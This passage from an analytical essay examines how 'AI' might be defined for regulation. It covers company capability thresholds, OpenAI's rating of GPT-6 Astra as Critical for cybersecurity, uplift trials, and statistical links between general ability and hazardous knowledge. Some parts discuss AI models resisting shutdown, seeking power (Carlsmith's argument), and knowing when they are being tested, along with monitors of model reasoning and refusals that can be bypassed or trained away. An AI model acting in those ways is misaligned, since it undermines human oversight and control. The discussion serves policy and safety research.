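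Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. One remedy they considered was to let an expert regulator keep a list of sufficiently dangerous capabilities and revise it as technology and society changed. They warned that the list might prove too rigid to keep pace with AI, or that the regulator might keep extending it until it overburdened developers. Legislatures could restrain the regulator by naming factors to consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm, but people would argue bitterly over the estimates.

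A developer also could not use a list of dangerous capabilities to predict whether a model it plans to train will have one of them. Some of the authors therefore preferred to define frontier AI development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities. A regulator could recognise such development without first judging how dangerous the result would be.

### The thresholds companies use

Companies have meanwhile drawn up lists of their own. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three areas:

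| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal alone |
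| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

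Some of these thresholds would be much easier to check than others. The threshold for critical self-improvement is a measurable speed of progress. If a step such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model took about 20 weeks in 2024, a comparable step would now have to take about four. But OpenAI could confirm this only after months of extremely fast progress, when the danger would already have arrived. The superhuman research agent is meant as an earlier sign, but it is vaguer.

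Whoever writes such a definition also chooses which capabilities to list. Shevlane and colleagues gave manipulation as an example, and *Frontier AI Regulation* included personalised disinformation among its four. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and deals with it through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A model that was exceptionally good at producing propaganda but had no other unusual skill would therefore cross none of the thresholds in the table. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, on a separate list for further research because it decided that they did not yet meet its five conditions.

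Anthropic also uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, with CB-2 the higher level and concerned with novel weapons. It found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one, because a single convincing demonstration can show that the capability is present, while testers who report its absence have to be confident that nobody else could bring it out. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways people have drawn new abilities from models after release, including further training on specialised data, better prompts and access to outside tools.

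### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI met this difficulty in cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra. It had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days.

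Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI made its decision on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* reports that the company concluded that Astra met the threshold after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that Astra had the dangerous capability, and it did so before it had proof. It introduced isolated testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Automated monitors began checking Astra's written reasoning and could trigger a security response to interrupt risky actions. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet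 meet the new requirements.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet specified them, so it was still working out the last step of its definition when the first model to need that step was already in development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead.

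OpenAI's September description of Astra is also a little looser than the threshold. The threshold requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI describes a model that can do this across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model whose operator approved every tenth step could still meet the second condition, but not the first. The difference may come only from putting the rule into plain language, but in a law it could decide a case.

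A later model provided more evidence about this level of skill. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives the company's figures. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

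Mozilla's classification is useful because it comes from outside OpenAI. The Linux figures are the company's own, and they include 360 flaws that were already known, which do not count towards a threshold about unknown flaws. Firefox and Linux are also only two pieces of software, though very widely used, and researchers took part in the work. The numbers show a formidable ability to find flaws, but not by themselves that the model can attack many critical systems without human intervention. The public has to rely on OpenAI's judgement for that.

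### What a trial with novices can show

It is fairly easy to check whether an attack on a computer program works, but much harder to check whether a chatbot would help a novice in a biology laboratory, because that depends on how well people carry out the physical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. On the main outcome, 5.2% of participants with AI models succeeded, against 6.6% of those without.

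The difference between the groups is too small to show that AI made the novices worse. Each group had about 77 people, so those percentages amount to four successes with AI and five without. With so few successes, a trial of this size would more often miss a true doubling of the success rate than detect it. A later estimate from the same trial, which considered the tasks one by one, put success with AI at about 1.4 times the rate without it. The interval around that estimate was wide, so the true effect could be quite different.

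The trial is evidence against the idea that these models turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It cannot show whether they gave a smaller advantage that would matter if many people tried. It also used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the much stronger ones of late 2026. Because its participants were novices, it did not test whether a model could help an expert create something new, which is the concern behind OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2.

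Applying such a trial to OpenAI's threshold raises another problem, because the threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. A comparison group that searches the internet in 2025 may have better help than those tools provided. The trial would then measure a smaller uplift than the one the threshold describes.

### Capability definitions as law

Schuett scored definitions by technical approach, application and capability against the same six requirements that "AI" had mostly failed:

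| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Of the three classes, only capabilities are clearly flexible, but a definition based on one capability still covers too many systems. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate their surroundings, but they pose very different risks. Such a definition also leaves out some systems it should cover, because a risk rarely comes from one capability alone.

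These scores depend partly on Schuett's examples, which are abilities such as physical interaction and automated decision-making rather than weapons or hacking skills. It is fairly clear whether a machine can move objects, but "meaningful" help to a novice comes in degrees, and a court could hardly measure it from the information it normally has. Critical capabilities would therefore probably score lower than Schuett's examples on precision and practicability. They might do better on over-inclusiveness, because a drafter selects them for being connected to a severe harm.

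The same trade-off appears in Schuett's advice on AGI. He suggests that lawmakers regulate capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this definition covers a program that gets better at chess by playing against itself. OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement excludes the chess program because it requires a fivefold increase in the speed of AI research. But that increase is measured against the pace of research in 2024, so the threshold will become outdated much sooner than Schuett's definition.

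### Unknown dangers and too many terms

Maas thinks risk-based definitions may be the most promising basis for regulation. They identify the points in AI development that people most want to notice before the consequences for society have played out. They also make the danger clear to the public and make it easier to compare the risks of different models. Most are more concrete than terms such as AGI, though he notes exceptions such as "artificial consciousness", which is very hard to test for.

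His first reservation is that nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. If a new kind of danger appears, regulators may not know how to classify a model that has it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi similarly objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable threats that meet all five conditions. Maas replies that people who manage the risks of any technology face this problem, and that an incomplete list is still worth having. That is a fair reply, but it does not excuse a company from looking for dangers missing from its list.

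Regulators must also decide which capabilities deserve attention first. Maas thinks this may be an advantage because it exposes disagreements about values. Someone who ranks biological weapons above mass surveillance has to explain why. Maas has a weaker answer to the worry that a separate term for each danger will overwhelm regulators and the public. His survey found risk-based terms in eight domains. Specialised terms work well within each domain, but someone responsible for all eight has to learn every term.

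Finally, people disagree about how to turn a term into a test, and Maas's main example is "frontier model". The term can be defined by training compute, by dangerous capabilities, or by comparison with the most capable models of the day. The comparison helps observers who have grown used to rapid progress notice it. But if regulators use this definition, a dangerous model drops out of regulation when better ones overtake it, even though it can do as much damage as before. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities avoids this problem, provided that someone can build tests that detect or predict them, which Maas regards as unfinished work.

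### Twelve company frameworks

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

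Low scores are unsurprising because the field is only a few years old and is being measured against industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' written commitments rather than their actions, and acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The comparison between companies is still informative because at least one company has already made each commitment counted in the 51%.

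Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, so Maas's first reservation describes a weakness in current practice. The frameworks concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking. Companies also scored poorly on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how they set thresholds. Even the best practices combined reached only 28% there, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues want a company to first state how probable and how severe a harm it will accept, then derive its capability thresholds from that. Every company scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance. Many thresholds instead rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

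The frameworks are often just as vague about what happens when a threshold is crossed. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company did so, each could relax its standards because the others had, and the industry could become less safe without any company breaking its own rules. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's use of the tools available in 2021, keeps the threshold from shifting in this way, but the safeguards a company attaches to it could still weaken.

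## Where do the two kinds of definition overlap?

In the same week of September 2026, people argued over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. This overlap may make the two kinds of definition seem to describe the same thing.

Two definitions can pick out the same things and still differ in meaning. Suppose the five tallest pupils in a school happen to be its five basketball players. "The five tallest pupils" and "the basketball team" then refer to the same children. But if a short pupil joined the team, a rule for the team would cover that pupil and a rule for the five tallest would not. Two definitions differ in meaning if a possible case meets only one of them, as the generalist and the toxin designer each do. Whether generality and dangerous skills go together in real models is a separate question that only measurement can settle.

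Some writers call generality a capability, and some lists of dangerous capabilities include general properties. A single definition can also describe both a system's form and its effect. A general property that is strong enough may also give a system dangerous skills.

### Generality as a capability

Schuett considers whether lawmakers could regulate AGI using his three classes of risk source. He thinks the technical approach would strongly affect the risks, but nobody can be sure which technique will lead to AGI. Applications are less helpful for a system that can do almost anything, although a law could distinguish a system that answers questions from one that carries out commands. The third class is capabilities, and he writes that the "decisive capability" of AGI is the generality of its intelligence. If a system exceeded human intelligence in all areas, humanity would become the second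 most intelligent species on Earth and might permanently lose its influence over the future.

Generality is a capability in the everyday sense, but testing for it requires many kinds of task, while a tester can check for a specific skill such as toxin design with one kind. Calling generality a capability also does not identify a harm. A high enough level of generality might count as a critical capability, because a system that general could change society by taking over office work, but a definition would then have to state the level.

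Schuett expects any definition of AGI to be too vague for law, so he would have lawmakers define recursive self-improvement instead. This is easier to define, but a program that improves itself is a grave threat mainly because it might become far more capable than people across tasks in general. The threat model therefore still depends on generality, which he considers too vague to define in law. A rule about recursive self-improvement would also miss any AGI that human engineers built without a self-improving system.

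### Dangers that are general properties

Most of the critical capabilities that Maas cites from earlier lists point to a recognisable harm, such as cyber-offence, deception, surveillance and gaining access to weapons. But he also includes long-horizon planning and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). Neither of these is a harm; a system that can plan months ahead could, for example, use the skill to run a clinical trial.

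Planning and situational awareness are on the list because many threat models need them. A hacking model that loses track of its work after ten minutes cannot carry out a break-in that takes three weeks. However, a critical capability has to enable extreme harm or a major change in society by itself, and planning does not obviously do this. A model that planned very well but knew nothing about biology or computers would be of limited use to a terrorist. It seems more accurate to call planning and situational awareness general properties that make other skills more dangerous.

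Autonomy appears on both sides of Maas's scheme. He lists "autonomous machine intelligence" as an essence-based term and "artificial capable intelligence", meaning AI that can "achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight", as a risk-based one. The second definition is close to the ordinary meaning of autonomy. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its 2023 summit on AI safety, defines "autonomous" as able to operate, act or decide without human oversight. Maas's two terms describe much the same property and differ mainly in what people expect to follow from it.

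### A form and an effect in one definition

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains, describes only a form. Maas also lists a definition of "machine superintelligence" under both headings, labeling it "form & impact". It begins with "general artificial intelligence greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and adds that the system can bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances across many sectors, much faster than they happen today.

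The second part of the definition matters only if a system could meet the first part and fail the second. A superintelligence that took ten years to produce each answer would be an example, because it would outthink everyone but would not revolutionise anything quickly. If no one would ever build such a system, the second part excludes no real system and only shows why the first part is important.

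The effect in this example is a change in society, which need not be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues combine the two kinds of definition by defining frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Some statutes also combine them. Requiring both conditions makes a rule less over-inclusive but may exclude dangerous systems. The definition by Anderljung and colleagues excludes the toxin designer, for example, because it is not a foundation model. Requiring only one of the conditions would include the toxin designer, along with every highly capable foundation model that has no dangerous capabilities.

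### Does superintelligence include weapon design?

If a strong enough general property guaranteed the dangerous skills, a lawmaker could define superintelligence without listing those skills. The argument would be that a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains, and designing weapons is cognitive work, so a superintelligence is better than humans at designing weapons.

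The argument is not valid, because "virtually all" allows exceptions. A system that beat people in 999 fields out of 1,000, but was hopeless at weapon design, would still be a superintelligence. Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary in how many exceptions they allow and in which humans they use for comparison, so they also vary in what they imply about weapons:

| Definition | What follows about weapon design |
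|---|---|
| AGI: satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks | Nothing |
| AGI: as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult | Nothing, because most such adults could not design a serious weapon |
| AGI: can solve almost all tasks that humans can solve | Likely, because some humans can do it, but it could be an exception |
| Superintelligence: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | Very likely, but it could be an exception |
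| Superintelligence: significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects | It follows, if weapon design counts as one of the respects |

Another definition in Maas's appendix describes a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in nearly all fields, and specifies that these include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A system that lacked social skills would not qualify, so this definition comes close to guaranteeing that a superintelligence can manipulate people. It does not guarantee that such a system can design a weapon, although scientific creativity would help.

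In practice, a superintelligence is unlikely to be bad at weapon design, because the field draws on ordinary chemistry, biology and engineering. Someone who designs medicines has to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them, and can use the same predictions to look for poisons. The researchers who found more than 40,000 toxic candidates with a drug-discovery system did much the same. A superintelligence could be bad at weapon design if its developers had deliberately kept parts of chemistry and virology out of its training, but even then it might work out what was missing.

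A superintelligent AI could very probably design weapons because of how the sciences are connected, but the word "superintelligence" doesn't itself imply this ability. The UK government is suitably cautious in writing that highly capable general-purpose agents, if anyone builds them, "might" exceed human experts in weapons design, political strategy or self-improvement.

An AI that can design a weapon also may not be able to make one. A language model on its own only produces text. The UK government describes how developers turn such a model into an agent with a scaffold, a program that has the model plan towards a goal step by step and gives it tools such as a web browser. By 2023, such agents could already help with chemical synthesis by searching the web and writing code to operate robotic equipment. Without tools or a human helper, a superintelligence could design a weapon perfectly but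 have no way to build it. Hacking needs little more than a network connection, and persuasion only needs someone to talk to, so superior general ability could lead to harm more directly in those areas than in biology.

Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the skill, so it would still meet a definition based on capability. Refusing does reduce the harm, at least until someone finds a way around the refusals or steals the model and removes them by further training.

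A dangerous capability can also imply general ones. Among the risk-based terms, Maas lists AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. A system could hardly do that without being able to read, calculate, write programs, design experiments and plan. It might lack some abilities, such as recognising a tune, but it would be well on the way to AGI. By contrast, a system can design toxins with hardly any generality. How much a risk-based definition overlaps with AGI therefore depends on which danger the drafter has chosen.

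Dangerous skills may arrive before superintelligence, which is the main problem for a regulator who relies on a definition of superintelligence to cover them. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity when ARC Prize's co-founder thought there was not enough evidence to call it AGI, let alone superintelligence, so a law that applied only to superintelligence would not have covered it.

### Hard cases in Maas's lists

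Maas places all four of the following terms in the risk-based group, but most of the definitions he quotes do not mention a critical capability. The last column classifies each term by what a system must be like to qualify, regardless of why anyone coined the term:

| Term | Maas's heading | Classification by wording |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Economic capabilities | Essence-based |
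| APS systems | Hazardous capabilities | Both |
| AI systems of concern | Hazardous capabilities | Essence-based |
| Advanced AI | Hazardous capabilities | Essence-based in one definition, mainly a comparison with existing systems in the other |

One definition of high-level machine intelligence requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Another requires machines to perform as well as an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economic tasks, which is hard to distinguish from AGI. Maas presumably treats the term as risk-based because machines that met the first definition would transform the economy. But that definition does not single out any one ability, and the transformation would come from the machines' wide range of abilities and low cost.

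Maas also puts two very similar definitions of AI that can do people's jobs in two other groups. AI that can replace a human because it is equally cheap and usable in the same situations appears under human-level AI, which is essence-based. The definition in OpenAI's charter, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, appears under societal change.

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets three conditions for such a system:

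- *Advanced capability.* It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would result from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

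The term "APS system" combines both kinds of definition, because a system must meet conditions on advanced capability, planning and awareness to qualify. The capability condition selects tasks by their consequences, as a risk-based definition does. It does not require breadth, so a system that was brilliant only at persuasion might meet it. The planning and awareness conditions describe the form of the system. Neither invented system qualifies, because the generalist is no better than a competent adult and the toxin designer does not plan or understand power.

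Carlsmith needs both elements because a capable agent that has its own objectives and understands that power would help achieve them might actively work against the people trying to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. His definition still doesn't include the danger, since a system that never sought power over anyone could be an APS system. The possibility of building APS systems is only the first of six premises in his argument, and later premises claim that some of these systems will seek power and disempower humanity. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 through all six steps at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. Maas records "power-seeking AI" as another name for APS systems, but that name assumes the power-seeking that Carlsmith argues for separately.

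*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) applies its title, which suggests danger, to highly capable systems that are also high in "Property X", the paper's label for a cluster of characteristics such as agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning. Property X concerns only one of the paper's three components of risk, the hazard in the system itself. The other two are the exposure created by where people deploy the system and the vulnerability of those who are badly prepared for it.

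Matteucci and colleagues compare capability to a country's total power generation and Property X to carbon emissions. A large supply of clean energy or a small supply of dirty energy does little harm to the climate, but a large supply of dirty energy is a problem. A government could cap total generation, switch to cleaner sources or capture the carbon. The equivalents for AI are to limit capability, limit Property X or align AI with human intentions. Matteucci and colleagues favour steering development towards systems low in Property X. They expect such systems to deliver most of the benefits of AI, including new drugs and better diagnosis, although the limits would affect areas such as autonomous scientific discovery and military operations.

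Matteucci and colleagues' ratings of real systems show why the term is essence-based. They gave AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, a rating of none or low because it has no agency, does no long-term planning and works in a narrow domain. The same reasons apply to the toxin designer, so it would not be a system of concern however deadly its proposals were. They gave the highest rating to GATO, a Google DeepMind system that performs many kinds of task, because it combines planning and strategic awareness across a range of domains. They did not claim that GATO had any particular dangerous skill.

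Property X has no agreed definition or direct test yet, as they acknowledge. They expect experts to give similar ratings, but they have published only their own. The software around a model could also change its rating. They rated ChatGPT low to medium in 2023, partly because it had no agency, but the same kind of model could already run inside a scaffold that made it plan and act.

Maas's list of hazardous systems gives two definitions of "advanced AI". The first is "systems that are highly capable and general purpose", which *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* traces to a 2023 paper on international institutions by Ho and colleagues. It doesn't mention hazards. The second covers systems "substantially more capable (and dangerous)" than existing ones, though not necessarily general. It doesn't specify the kind of danger, so in practice a reader would have to compare a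 system with those that already exist. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* recommends "advanced AI" as a neutral default, but warns that speakers have to explain what they mean by "advanced". It is unclear what share of systems would count today or in a few years.

### Three meanings of "frontier model"

"Frontier model" can be defined by training compute, by comparison with other models or by dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer trained a model in 2024 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it was the best model of its day but showed no dangerous skills in any test.

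If the term is defined by training compute, this model is above the lower of the two thresholds Maas quotes and below the higher one. Whichever threshold a regulator adopts, the model's classification will stay the same unless someone trains it further.

If "frontier" is defined by comparison with other models, the model was at the frontier in 2024 and had probably left it by 2026. In 2023, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* made the same point about GPT-4, which would presumably stop being a frontier model when a much more powerful GPT-5 came out.

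If the term refers to dangerous capabilities, the model did not qualify at release, based on its test results. It might qualify later, even years after it has stopped being impressive, because people can add to its abilities after release. The UK government points out that they can do so at a small fraction of the original cost.

The UK government defined frontier AI by comparison with existing models, as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition doesn't mention danger. If "today's" means October 2023, the threshold is fixed, and models much weaker than Astra can meet it. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the threshold rises with every major release.

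Maas quotes another definition under the heading "unexpected capabilities". It requires a model to be close to or above the average of the most capable existing models, and to differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Presumably this is because people have little experience of such models and cannot predict what they will do. That is a good reason to test them carefully, but it does not identify a danger to test for.

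The definition based on dangerous capabilities strays furthest from the ordinary meaning of "frontier". *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* observes that the definition by Anderljung and colleagues would presumably include future models that are powerful by the standards of 2023 but not cutting-edge when they appear. A safety regulator might well want to include those models, but a court that read "frontier" in its ordinary sense could easily reject that result.

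### Generality against potential for harm

The UK government sorted AI into four groups to explain what its 2023 summit would cover. The groups fit a grid of generality against potential for harm:

| | Lower potential for harm (outside the summit's scope) | Higher potential for harm (within scope) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Low-risk narrow systems, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as the drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for toxic molecules |
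| General | Foundation models behind the frontier, such as GPT-3 | Frontier AI, such as GPT-6 Astra |

The government named the groups but did not assign these systems to them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, shows that a system can be general without being good at much. A comment on *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who called GPT-3 general AI but said "we don't really feel comfortable calling it AGI" because people want human-level competence. When GPT-3 was asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, its answer put the eggs on the book and the bottle on the eggs.

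The two rows use different tests. A narrow system is within scope if it has dangerous capabilities, which is a risk-based test. A general system is within scope if it is at the frontier, which uses comparison with other models as a proxy for danger. Astra will therefore fall outside the scope once other models overtake it, even though its hacking skills will not have changed.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit*, the introduction to the event, explains that the scope included some narrow systems because nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, or how far narrow AI would create risks as a tool for general AI. Any definition that looks at systems one at a time has trouble when one system uses another as a tool. Suppose someone connects the generalist to the toxin designer. The toxin designer proposes a poison, and the generalist explains it to a novice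 in plain language and helps plan the next steps. Neither system could do this alone. An inspector who tested the generalist by itself would put it in the same cell as GPT-3.

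## Do dangerous capabilities rise with general ability?

If the models with the most general ability were always the best at hacking or biology, a regulator could use general ability as a proxy for danger. The two kinds of definition would cover the same models, despite differing in meaning. Researchers can check how nearly this holds by giving many models many tests and comparing the scores. Among general-purpose language models, hazardous knowledge has risen closely with general ability, but general ability is a poor guide to how models of similar strength differ in hazardous knowledge. The comparison excludes narrow systems such as the toxin designer because they cannot take the tests.

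### One number from many tests

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the tasks look unrelated. Factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence, measures how strong this pattern is. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how to apply the method to AI, with models in place of the people who sit a test and tasks in place of its questions. The analogy is mathematical, so using it doesn't require believing that a model thinks like a person.

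A researcher can measure general ability using a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. She rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores does not dominate. She then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it can serve as its score for general ability. The component's share of the total variation shows how well this single score summarizes the table.

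That share depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair among *n* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. For three benchmarks with correlations of 0.7, it is 2.4 / 3, or 80%. If the correlations were zero, a single number could account for only a third of the variation, the same as one benchmark by itself.

A principal component also includes variation specific to individual benchmarks. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates this from the variation that benchmarks share, and builds its factors only from the shared part. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses it for this reason.

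Even a table of random numbers has a largest factor, so researchers use parallel analysis to rule out chance. They generate many random tables of the same size and keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of them. In *One Capability or Many?*, the largest factor had a size of 9.53, where 1 is the variation of a single benchmark. This was above its cut-off of 1.79. The second factor had a size of 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57, so the analysis kept only the first.

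### How much does general ability explain?

Several recent analyses found a dominant general factor, but their estimates of its share of the variation range from half to nine-tenths. The lowest estimate comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Three analyses from 2026 found larger shares: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

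| Analysis | Data | Share of variation | Further factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, on benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50% | One, borderline |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset called WILD | Almost 70% | Up to two |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | None |
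| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | None |

The 90% figure is the least secure because it comes from only 19 models and five well-known tests. It is also far above the 40–60% that researchers usually attribute to general intelligence in humans. The same study found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not among the five. Two skills can therefore be almost unrelated even when there is one strong factor.

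Earlier analyses found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models that found three, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Another analysis found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation, plus a factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The number depends partly on which tests and models the researchers include.

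Correlations between benchmarks depend most on the range of models compared. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, using the order of the models rather than their exact scores. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories, although Epoch's notes on its method reverse these two figures. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates pushes correlations up. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a dataset with many such pairs will show a strong general factor regardless of how scores correlate among the newest models.

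Epoch also considers why the general factor exists. There may be a single underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything at once, which Epoch calls the "deep" possibility. Or there may be many separate abilities that rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to train each one, which it calls "contingent". Epoch notes that benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases.

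A regulator would have more reason to rely on the general score in the deep case than in the contingent case, where hacking skill keeps pace with general ability only while developers put similar effort into both. A company that invested heavily in one could break the pattern. Epoch's borderline second component gives some evidence that this can happen. It distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and its highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software persists in recent versions, while the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Anthropic has concentrated on coding, which has apparently not improved Claude's other skills equally.

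### A dangerous skill in two parts

The same idea can describe a dangerous skill. Let *g* be a model's general ability and *d* its dangerous skill, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

*d* = *r* × *g* + *u*,

where *r* is the correlation between the two and *u* is the part of the skill that general ability does not predict. General ability accounts for *r*² of the variation in the skill, and *u* accounts for the rest.

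The one-factor model in *AI Cartography* (2026) treats *u*, everything outside the general factor, as measurement error. This would be a mistake for a dangerous skill, because *u* then includes the effects of what developers did as well as noise. For example, they may have trained a model on examples of hacking or removed its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimated *r* for hazardous knowledge. They were investigating which "safety" benchmarks really measure general ability, since a company could present an ordinary improvement on such a test as progress in safety. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a capability score, then compared it with the models' scores on many safety tests. The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks' results, close to the 70.2% that the formula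 above gives for 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675, as these had.

Their test of hazardous knowledge was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. More capable models knew much more of what it asks:

| Area | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
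| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues print these numbers with minus signs because they reversed the scores so that a higher number means a safer model. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission exams that test much the same thing. By that standard, hazardous knowledge in these models was hard to tell apart from general ability.

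For several reasons, the relation may be weaker for dangerous skills today. The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to one with 70 billion or more, and such a wide spread inflates correlations. The capability score included tests of medical and general academic knowledge, which overlap with questions about biology and chemistry. The Proxy tests what a model knows, but a threat model usually depends on what a person or the model can do with that knowledge. The tested models are also more than two years old.

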